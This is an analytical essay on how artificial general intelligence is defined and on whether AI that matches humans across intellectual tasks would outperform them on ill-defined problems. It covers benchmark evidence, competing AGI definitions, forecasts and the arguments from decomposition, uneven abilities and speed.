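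Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange because its architecture differs from a brain's and it did not evolve, and they think it can be superhuman and subhuman even within one domain. For example, image recognition software that is usually accurate can misidentify a picture after a change too small for people to see. They reject critics' claim that such errors prove the software understands nothing, because people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score does not show that an AI system has broad abilities. IQ tests may predict other abilities in humans, but that doesn't mean they do so in AI systems.

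Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single test. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player has to find it without reopening boxes unnecessarily. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they had a record of them, so memory was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with the picture alone and 0.99 with the picture and a description in words, though the description added no new information about the boxes.

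The best defense of a single dimension is that the choice of weights matters little if abilities are strongly correlated. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.82, the average that Krakauer reports. One researcher gives half the weight to mathematics, another gives half to programming, and each divides the other half equally among the remaining four benchmarks. Their overall scores will still correlate at 0.97, so they will rank the models almost identically. If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.1, the overall scores would correlate at 0.67, and the choice of weights would matter a lot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale leaves out more when the correlations are weaker, but AI models' scores on existing benchmarks are strongly correlated.

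This reply works for comparing models with each other, but the claim compares AI with people. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and not much better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. A version of the index with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one.

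In the four-ability version, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, while experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. The lab notes that the science result probably reflects how much the models can recall more than their ability to do science. The details are uncertain because only 6% of the table had scores, and the lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. On the puzzles, the best models came out above the average person in six of the ten runs and below in the other four. The analysis dates from late August 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the newer ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

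A single dimension is a fair summary of how models differ from each other on benchmarks, but a poor way to compare them with people. A model could have the highest score on Epoch's index and still be worse than an ordinary adult at something the index barely measures.

### Are ability profiles becoming more even?

The evidence on whether AI ability is one quantity is mixed, partly because a model's profile of abilities can be called "even" in comparison with other models or with people. If all models are poor at the same task, a model that is equally poor at it will look even compared with other models but uneven compared with people.

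Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which compare each model with other models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models score relatively high in software engineering and relatively low in mathematics, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 that gap was less than one point, while the advantage in software engineering remained. Krakauer's results point towards specialisation instead, but they come from very few models, most of them older.

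The gaps between AI systems and people may be narrowing on tasks that researchers already measure. The Policy Lab forecasts that the best models will reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 if the recent trend continues. Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the versions of their tests that were hard for people were hard for models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern of difficulty about as well as people matched each other. The other eight models showed no match or tended to do better where people did worse. The sample is small, but it suggests that the most capable models may be becoming more like people on tests of this kind.

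New benchmarks continue to reveal other gaps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience, and reported that they struggle to do so. However, researchers tend to publish and discuss benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so new benchmarks probably make AI look more uneven than a random selection of tasks would. Older benchmarks have the opposite bias because developers have had years to work on them.

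## How general intelligence is defined for machines and in forecasts

The definition of AGI determines how uneven an AI system's abilities can be before people stop calling it general. It also affects how to judge the claim that AI matching humans on every intellectual task would outperform them on ill-defined problems. If a definition requires a system to handle ill-defined problems as well as people do, part of the claim is true by definition. If it covers only problems whose solutions can be scored, the claim is an open question. Under one mathematical definition, the claim has hardly any meaning.

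The first known definition of artificial general intelligence comes from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on international security. As METR recounts, it covered AI usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence. Military operations include ill-defined problems, such as deciding when a campaign has achieved enough to stop. According to Burnell and colleagues, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems" and learn to solve new ones. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to help with ill-defined problems.

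### Performance

According to *AGI Defined*, AGI is most commonly defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. If "task" includes ill-defined problems, such an AI would by definition at least match humans on them, and the only open question is whether it would outperform them. If "task" covers only tasks that can be tested, it is also an open question whether the AI would match humans on ill-defined problems.

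Small differences in how general intelligence is defined can change what a system must do to qualify. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a Wikipedia entry that required only the capacity to "understand or learn" any intellectual task a human can. A system could have that capacity before it did any of those tasks well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis's version, which covers "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". "Pretty much" allows for exceptions, which could include ill-defined problems.

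Majumdar objects that the common definition doesn't specify what counts as a task, an ability or an acceptable failure, or what resources the system may use. Acceptable failure is especially hard to specify for ill-defined problems. For example, people often regret the careers they choose, and nobody has said how often a system's career advice could lead to regret before the system no longer matched a human adviser.

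Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Architects, managers and ministers are paid to deal with ill-defined problems, but a system could meet this definition without being good at any of them, because it only has to outperform humans at "most" work. Suppose such problems make up 30% of paid work by value. A system that outperformed people at 60% of all paid work could do so entirely within the other 70%. If the definition required 95% instead of "most", the system would have to outperform people at ill-defined work worth at least 25% of the total. The definition also leaves out unpaid problems, such as deciding how to live one's own life.

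The Decoder describes a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI under which artificial general intelligence (AGI) must also be able to earn early investors about $100 billion. *A Definition of AGI* rejects profit as a criterion because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. A company could reach the target by selling only solutions to well-defined problems, so reaching it would be no evidence that AI matching humans on every intellectual task would outperform them on ill-defined problems.

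In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everyone. They rated the best chatbots of the time as emerging. A superhuman AGI would by definition outperform people on every problem in the range, while a competent one may or may not outperform them on ill-defined problems. But they did not fix a list of tasks, so whoever writes the tests decides whether the range includes ill-defined problems.

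### Human abilities

DeepMind's latest framework, by Burnell and colleagues, measures the faculties people use in tasks. It covers more of what ill-defined problems require than most definitions do, including the abilities to set and maintain goals and to generate new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. But it does not separately measure the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing or a question is worth asking.

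Burnell and colleagues also chose not to make creativity a faculty. People usually call something creative if it is both new and good, but the researchers consider judgements of quality "highly subjective and domain specific", especially for things unlike anything that came before. They would instead test related abilities, such as producing many different ideas, but these tests have the same weakness as human creativity tests.

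They argue that a system which lags behind people in any of the ten faculties lacks the generality of human intelligence. They do not claim that a system equal to people in all ten can do everything people can. That remains an open question because, they say, researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to performance in the real world.

*A Definition of AGI*, whose 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, turns the standard of a well-educated adult into a score. It takes ten abilities from the psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities, gives each a weight of 10%, and requires 100% for AGI. It rates two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025:

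| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
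| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List ways to get a reluctant child to go to school | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so we can infer little about newer systems from the scores. Replacing the equal weights with others would change the totals but not which systems count as AGI, because a system needs full marks on everything. *A Definition of AGI* warns against relying on the total, since a model could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, and it warns that developers can hide such gaps. For example, a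 model can reread a whole project every time someone asks about it, which looks like memory but becomes expensive and unreliable when the work takes weeks.

They describe the tasks as "well-scoped", and few of them resemble ill-defined problems. The closest in the table is the reluctant child, but that task tests only how readily someone thinks of several solutions. A parent with that problem would also want to know which idea will work on this child and whether the child has a good reason to stay at home. A system could score 100% without having to choose a goal, so these tasks also leave open whether it would outperform humans on ill-defined problems.

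### Learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. This efficiency depends on the skill reached, the learner's prior knowledge, how much practice it gets, and how far new situations differ from the ones it has practised on. If two learners with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

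Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a similar standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet and would have read far less than a person. By one measure, AI systems now learn faster than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But that measure counts only actions taken during the game and leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition would include.

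Chollet's definition still needs a measure of skill, and in his formal version every task comes with a scoring function. Learners can improve at chess because they find out whether they won, but someone who chooses a career never finds out how the alternative would have gone, so even a very efficient learner may have little to learn from. It is an open question whether a system that matched people at learning scored tasks would outperform them on tasks without a score.

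### A sum over all environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general definition in 2007. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count more. Υ(π), the agent's intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E.

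Suppose one environment needs a program of 10 bits and another needs 20. Their weights are about one in a thousand and one in a million. If an agent's score rose by 0.001 in the simple environment and fell from perfect to zero in the complex one, its total would barely change. If "matching humans" means having the same total as a person, a system could match humans and still do far worse than they do in complex environments.

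No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the measure exactly. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Legg and Hutter acknowledging that turning the measure into a test would require overcoming practical challenges.

Ill-defined problems pose a more basic difficulty because every environment in the sum supplies a reward, so every problem in it already has a score. To include the question of how to live, someone would have to write a program that rewards some lives more than others. One program might reward income and another friendship. Both are in E, and the formula gives more weight to the shorter one, but a program's length doesn't determine whether its standard is the right one for a life.

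In Legg and Hutter's terms, the claim that a system outperforms people at living well has meaning only if there is a fact about how well a life goes. Someone who believes there is such a fact could argue that the right reward exists even if nobody can write it down. The claim would then be meaningful, but nobody could use the formula to test it, because nobody could pick out the right environment.

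Majumdar's definition has the same feature. He defines a task as an environment paired with a function that scores everything that happens in it. He allows for goals, but assumes a procedure that turns each one into such a task. For an ill-defined problem, that conversion may be most of the work of solving it. For example, an architect who could turn "a house we'll be happy in" into a scoring function would have little left to do except search for a design that scores well.

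### The level of an individual

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego compare AI with individual people. They don't require an AI system to do everything, be free of errors, think like a human or surpass people to count as generally intelligent.

Johnson explains that they look for evidence in three tiers. The first is adequate conversation. In one study using a Turing test, in which a judge talks by text to a person and a machine, people took GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers.

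This definition covers some ill-defined problems, since creative and practical reasoning involve them. But it requires only competence, and a system can meet it while being worse than most people at some things, just as a person can be very bad at managing money and still have general intelligence. An AGI in this sense may therefore not satisfy the claim's premise that it matches humans on every intellectual task.

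### The definitions compared

Because the definitions measure different things, one system can satisfy some of them and fail others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several types of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. Those based on human abilities and on learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic ones without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He selected and scored the definitions himself, so others might have classified some differently.

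| Definition | Does it include ill-defined problems? | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any intellectual task, including ill-defined ones | Yes | A tie is true by definition, superiority is open |
| Any testable intellectual task | No | Open |
| OpenAI's charter | Some of those that people do for pay | Open |
| Levels of AGI, competent | Depends on the tests | Open |
| Levels of AGI, superhuman | Depends on the tests | True by definition for whatever the tests cover |
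| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Partly, through goal setting and scientific discovery | Open |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Hardly at all | Open |
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | Only once they have a scoring rule | Open |
| Legg and Hutter's sum | No, since every environment supplies a reward | Meaningless unless a correct reward exists |
| Chen and colleagues' individual standard | Some, at a competent level | Open, and the system may not meet the premise |

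### Is any intelligence general?

Some researchers think all these definitions are mistaken because no intelligence is general, including ours. They base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems show that any two methods of searching for solutions do equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, two forecasters might see whether it rains on Monday and Tuesday and then predict Wednesday's weather. One always predicts the same weather as Tuesday's, and the other always predicts the opposite. Each is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences of wet and dry days. The first does better in practice only because real weather tends to persist.

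Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence seems general only because people can't see their own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess, since computers beat him easily and he seems good only compared with other people. Yampolskiy quotes another example from LeCun. If a surgeon randomly rearranged the roughly one million fibres of a baby's optic nerve, the eye would still send the brain the same information, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

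Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about the limits, but Yampolskiy quotes a better reply from Chollet. The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, but in the real world physical laws make some patterns much more common than others, so a method that suits those patterns can be better than its rivals at nearly every problem anyone will face. Chollet calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense" for this reason. Yampolskiy also cites work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because the laws of physics favour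 simple patterns that such networks can learn easily.

The claim is about problems that people have, so generality across real-world problems is enough for it. The theorems also average scores, so they don't apply to problems that have no score.

Goldfeder and colleagues' more relevant argument is that a system that spreads limited computing power over many tasks will usually do worse than one that concentrates on a single task. They conclude that different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry. This mostly compares one machine with another. A general AI system could give worse legal advice than a specialised one and still give better advice than a lawyer. But they also think evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival. If so, people may have an advantage at raising children that they don't have at choosing research questions, a task nobody did until recently.

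They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. If "any task" includes ill-defined problems, such a system would by definition outperform people on them once it had time to adapt. But when they explain how AI can surpass people without imitating them, they refer to systems that "optimize well-defined objectives". They also measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, and there may be no way to tell when a system has finished learning an ill-defined task.

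Yampolskiy also denies that people are general, but he keeps the term AGI and defines it much more demandingly, as a system that can learn anything any agent could learn. AGI is then the same as superintelligence, so the claim that it would outperform people on ill-defined problems is nearly trivial. He suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by combining many methods and choosing between them, but the theorems still apply, because the methods and the rule for choosing between them together form a single method.

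### How wording changes forecasts

The wording of a question about AGI can shift the forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks two similar questions: when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do this for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, as Aguilera Briones reports. A year earlier the dates were 2060 and 2164, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69.

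The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to perform every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

One explanation is that "task" makes people think of something with a clear brief, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" reminds them of everything in a job that nobody has written down. If so, the respondents expect machines to take much longer to master ill-defined work. But respondents who got the question about occupations also had to think of a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, which may have pushed their answers later. The results can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

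Both questions also ask when machines will be better than people, not when they will match them. If "every task" includes ill-defined problems, machines that met the description would outperform people on those by definition. The 2047 forecast therefore does not show that AI that only matches people would go on to outperform them.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses lists of tests to define general AI in its two main questions on the subject. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, answer questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. For the stronger question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions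 in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

Almost everything on both lists is well-defined, so the questions can be settled. The Turing tests are the closest to an exception, because a judge could ask for advice about anything, but a system passes by sounding like a person, which doesn't require giving good advice. A date from either question is therefore a forecast of when AI will have testable skills, not of when it will match people at choosing research questions, let alone outperform them.

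### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Without any of these, nobody can tell whether they meant that Astra handles ill-defined problems as well as people do.

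Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's statement was closer to marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but in this dispute he used a different standard, from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

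The bet lists ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
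7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize quality with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality with little or no human help.
10. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage would count success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society. The books, screenplays and discoveries are the most ill-defined tasks, and a system would have to succeed at one or more of them to reach eight. This makes the list more relevant to the claim than any exam. But Forrester reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Hardly anyone can write a prize-winning novel, so a system that could would already have outperformed nearly everyone at one ill-defined problem,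 and writing as well as an ordinary novelist would not be enough to pass.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests proposed over the decades and concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Some of the older proposals are less well-defined than modern benchmarks. Nils Nilsson wanted machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it, though the result doesn't have to be good. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace and Turing tests.

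It had much more evidence on benchmarks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a set of research-level math problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on one called AutomationBench, so the results were uneven even among tasks with a score. The society also noted that OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced it. One model's achievement doesn't show that another model is general, and the combined best results of several systems don't show that any one of them is an AGI.

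Musser observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived with the early language models, while Goertzel thinks that even Astra lacks a creative spark. The two could disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed on all its benchmark scores.

More precise tests would settle some, but not all, of these disputes. If a test requires books of Pulitzer Prize quality, someone still has to judge them without a scoring rule. In 2012 none of the three finalists for the Pulitzer Prize for fiction won a majority of the board's votes, so the board gave no award.

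## Arguments that broad ability implies superiority on ill-defined problems

Most definitions of AGI leave open whether it would outperform people on ill-defined problems, so anyone who believes it would needs an argument from its broad ability. Stronger definitions assume superiority from the start, so they can't supply that argument for a machine that only matches people. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he concluded that such a machine could design even better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote, explicitly includes "general wisdom and social skills".

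Four other arguments are meant to work without that assumption. They are based on how people break problems up, how uneven AI abilities are, how fast computers are, and how human intelligence originated.

### Decomposition

Simon thought that people solve ill-defined problems by turning them, piece by piece, into well-defined ones. This suggests an argument:

1. People solve an ill-defined problem by dividing it into well-defined pieces and solving those.
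2. An AI system that matches humans on every intellectual task can solve each piece at least as well as they can.
3. It can therefore solve the whole problem at least as well.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client sets a budget, and the architect then recalls that a house needs a floor plan and a structure. The structure includes a roof and utilities, and the utilities include plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect gets to the heating, more requirements come to mind. The system should keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and the walls lose heat at a known rate. By then, choosing a fuel and a way to distribute the heat is close to an engineering exercise.

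Simon sketches a machine that could work in the same way. One part solves whatever well-defined problem is in front of it, while the other notices familiar features of the situation and retrieves relevant knowledge from a large memory, which adds new requirements and options to the problem. He thought this large memory was the main thing that the programs of his day lacked. Language models have since been trained on more text about houses than any architect could read, so they probably now surpass people in this kind of memory.

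But the pieces of a design affect each other. An architect might choose a heating system to suit the floor plan, then move a wall and forget why the pipes went where they did. Simon accepts that a finished design can violate requirements it met earlier, and that some requirements never come to mind. He thinks good architects limit the damage by choosing pieces that are as self-contained as possible.

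He also quotes an account of how the British navy designed battleships. The Sea Lords decided on the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, and about fourteen departments then worked on the details. When the requirements turned out to conflict, the departments met and agreed on the compromises "which will least impair the value of the ship".

The argument is weakest on those compromises, because the engineers could test whether the engines worked, but nobody could look up how much armour was worth giving up for an extra knot of speed. The order of the work also matters. Simon notes that an architect who designs the façade before the rooms will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms. An AI system could therefore solve every piece perfectly and still design a bad house because it chose the wrong pieces or tackled them in the wrong order.

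In Simon's example the architect chooses the pieces, and people who work with AI often still do this themselves. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman describes an engineer who gives the AI a design document and gets back working software that the AI has measured and improved. The engineer had presumably made the main design decisions before handing over the document.

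Simon conceded that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into giving it structure, before the program starts. But he and his colleague Allen Newell rejected the objection that this is the only real problem solving. If it were, they replied, a series of similar tasks would contain just one problem, because people could reuse the structure from the first task on all the others. Yet a second crossword still takes work for someone who has already solved one.

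The reply shows that solving the pieces takes real work, but not that a system good at solving them is also good at choosing them. It might not be, because, as Simon himself describes, a problem solver fits new information into the forms it already has. This helps it understand the information but also limits what it can see. A system that had mostly practised on well-defined problems might, as people sometimes do, treat a couple's arguments about housework as a scheduling problem when one of them actually wants to feel appreciated.

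The choice of pieces matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person divides a problem sensibly half the time and, when they do, gets all the pieces right 60% of the time, so they succeed 30% of the time. A system that divides problems equally well and never fails on a piece would succeed 50% of the time. But if it found a sensible division only a quarter of the time, it would succeed 25% of the time, less often than the person, even though it never fails on a piece.

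The argument therefore needs general intelligence in the inclusive sense, because in the testable sense the second premise covers the pieces but not the choice of pieces. Even in the inclusive sense, the argument shows only that the system would match people. A system that matched the person at both stages would also succeed 30% of the time, so it must be better at something to outperform people.

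### Surplus

If AI abilities grow unevenly, that is a reason to think AI that matches humans on every intellectual task would outperform them on ill-defined problems. Brockman told Kantrowitz that existing AI was "absolutely superhuman at many tasks" but still struggled with some very basic ones. He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it was "still going to be jagged", but that its weakest abilities would improve enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

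If abilities grow at different rates, the others will have passed human level by the time the last one reaches it. For example, a system might reach human level at proofs in 2025, at diagnosis in 2026, and at giving advice in 2029. It wouldn't match people on all three until 2029, and by then it would have had four years to improve further at proofs and three at diagnosis. Unless abilities tend to stall at human level, a system that exactly matches people at everything will probably never exist, and any system that is at least as good as people at everything will be much better than them at many things.

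This part of the argument is convincing, but the AI's lead is entirely on well-defined tasks. In the example, the system is much better than people at proofs but no better at giving advice. If ill-defined problems are the last on which AI catches up, the argument shows that AI will be superhuman at everything except those problems.

Brockman gives a reason to expect that order. He said that AI developers had become very good at training models on tasks they could measure, starting with mathematics and programming, where they have a "perfect verifier". Poems are much harder to grade, so developers have been less able to teach models to write good ones. He thinks this is changing, partly because AI can now grade work against a list of criteria.

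An ill-defined problem might require finding options, recalling facts and judging what matters. The argument that a lead on other tasks implies a lead on such problems also assumes that strength in one of these abilities can substitute for strength in another.

| | Finding options | Recalling facts | Judging what matters | Average | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
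| System | 140 | 140 | 70 | 117 | 70 |

If performance is the average of the three parts, the system wins 117 to 70, but if performance is only as good as the weakest part, the two tie. In that case, the system's extra 70 points at finding options and recalling facts don't improve its performance.

Success at planning a family holiday probably depends more on the planner's average ability across the parts of the task than on their weakest ability. A planner who knows about thousands of places can make up for a vague idea of what the family enjoys, because a long list is likely to include something that suits everyone. Deciding well whether an elderly mother should move into a care home depends more on the weakest ability. Someone who can't decide whether her safety matters more than her independence won't get much help from a list of 200 care homes.

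Even there, facts can change the decision. Someone who believes that a care home is the only safe choice may think differently after learning that a nurse could visit every day. Few problems strictly follow the weakest-part rule, and the system still scores higher under a milder one. If the three scores are multiplied, so that a low score on one lowers the whole result, the cube root of the product is 111 for the system and 70 for the person.

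All of this depends on the system being as good as people at judging what matters. If it scored 60 for judgement instead of 70, its average would still be much higher than theirs, at 113 to 70, but it would lose by 60 to 70 on problems where the weakest ability determines the result. On those problems, a small shortfall in judgement could cancel out an enormous lead in knowledge.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman also recalls being inspired by the idea of a machine that could understand problems people cannot, such as how to get along better as a society. He thinks people may not be best placed to solve such problems, and that a machine might do better by looking through more data and combining a deeper understanding of many fields.

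Brockman may be right about part of the problem. Nobody can read every study of what reduces violence or builds trust between neighbours, and a system that had read them all might find policies that everyone else had missed. But people also disagree about how much freedom or money they would give up to get along better, and reading more studies won't settle that disagreement. In the same interview, he says that people must always keep their judgement and oversight, but his reason is that people matter, not that they will always judge better.

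The surplus argument can hold even if intelligence is many separate abilities rather than one general capacity, as long as each ability is at or above human level. It is therefore compatible with Gary Marcus's view. According to R&D World, he told an audience at the Royal Society that "the mind is not one thing" and that its different parts work in different ways. But if he is right, a strength in one part may be less likely to make up for a weakness in another.

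### Speed and copies

A machine that thinks no better than a person might still think much faster, and its owners could run many copies of it at once. *Superintelligence 5* is a reading guide to the chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that distinguishes three ways to exceed human intelligence. A "speed" superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A "collective" one combines many smaller minds, and a "quality" one can do things that people in practice can't. According to the guide, Bostrom writes that electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons. Good (1962) thought that machines could also work together better than people, because they could exchange information fast enough to act as a single machine, while people on a committee have to talk to each other.

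The argument is that a system that matches people on a single attempt can make 100 attempts while a person makes one, and the best of 100 will usually be better than a single attempt.

Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being good. The chance that all 100 attempts are bad is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one is good 99.4% of the time. But if the system picks one of the 100 at random, its answer is still good only 5% of the time. Extra attempts help only if the system has a way to tell which are good. A proof checker can do this for proofs. For an ill-defined problem, the system needs some other judge, which could be a person, another AI system or the system itself.

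An imperfect judge captures only part of the gain from making many attempts. Suppose 5% of attempts are good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will on average approve 4.5 good ones and 9.5 bad ones, so only 32% of approved attempts are good. Making 1,000 attempts leaves that share unchanged, because the judge then approves about 45 good ones and 95 bad ones. A judge that approved only 1% of bad attempts would raise the share to about 83%. Beyond a certain point, better judgement helps far more than extra speed.

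Even so, 32% is much better than 5%. A person with the same judgement who had time for only three attempts would end up with a good answer about 12% of the time. A system that matches people at both producing and judging answers would therefore gain an advantage from extra attempts, but the quality of its judgement would limit that advantage.

The advantage is smaller when people already have plenty of options. Someone choosing a career can look at thousands of careers that other people have had, and their main difficulty is knowing which would suit them. Thinking faster also doesn't make events in the world happen sooner. A system that thinks a million times faster than a parent still has to wait about twenty years to find out how a child turns out.

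One reply is that copies of the AI can also judge answers. If five copies each judged correctly 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and the chance of ending up with a good answer would rise to about 86%. But copies of one model share the same training, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all five always agreed, they would judge no better than one copy, and the chance of a good answer would fall back to 32%. A panel of people with different backgrounds may judge better than a much larger number of identical machines.

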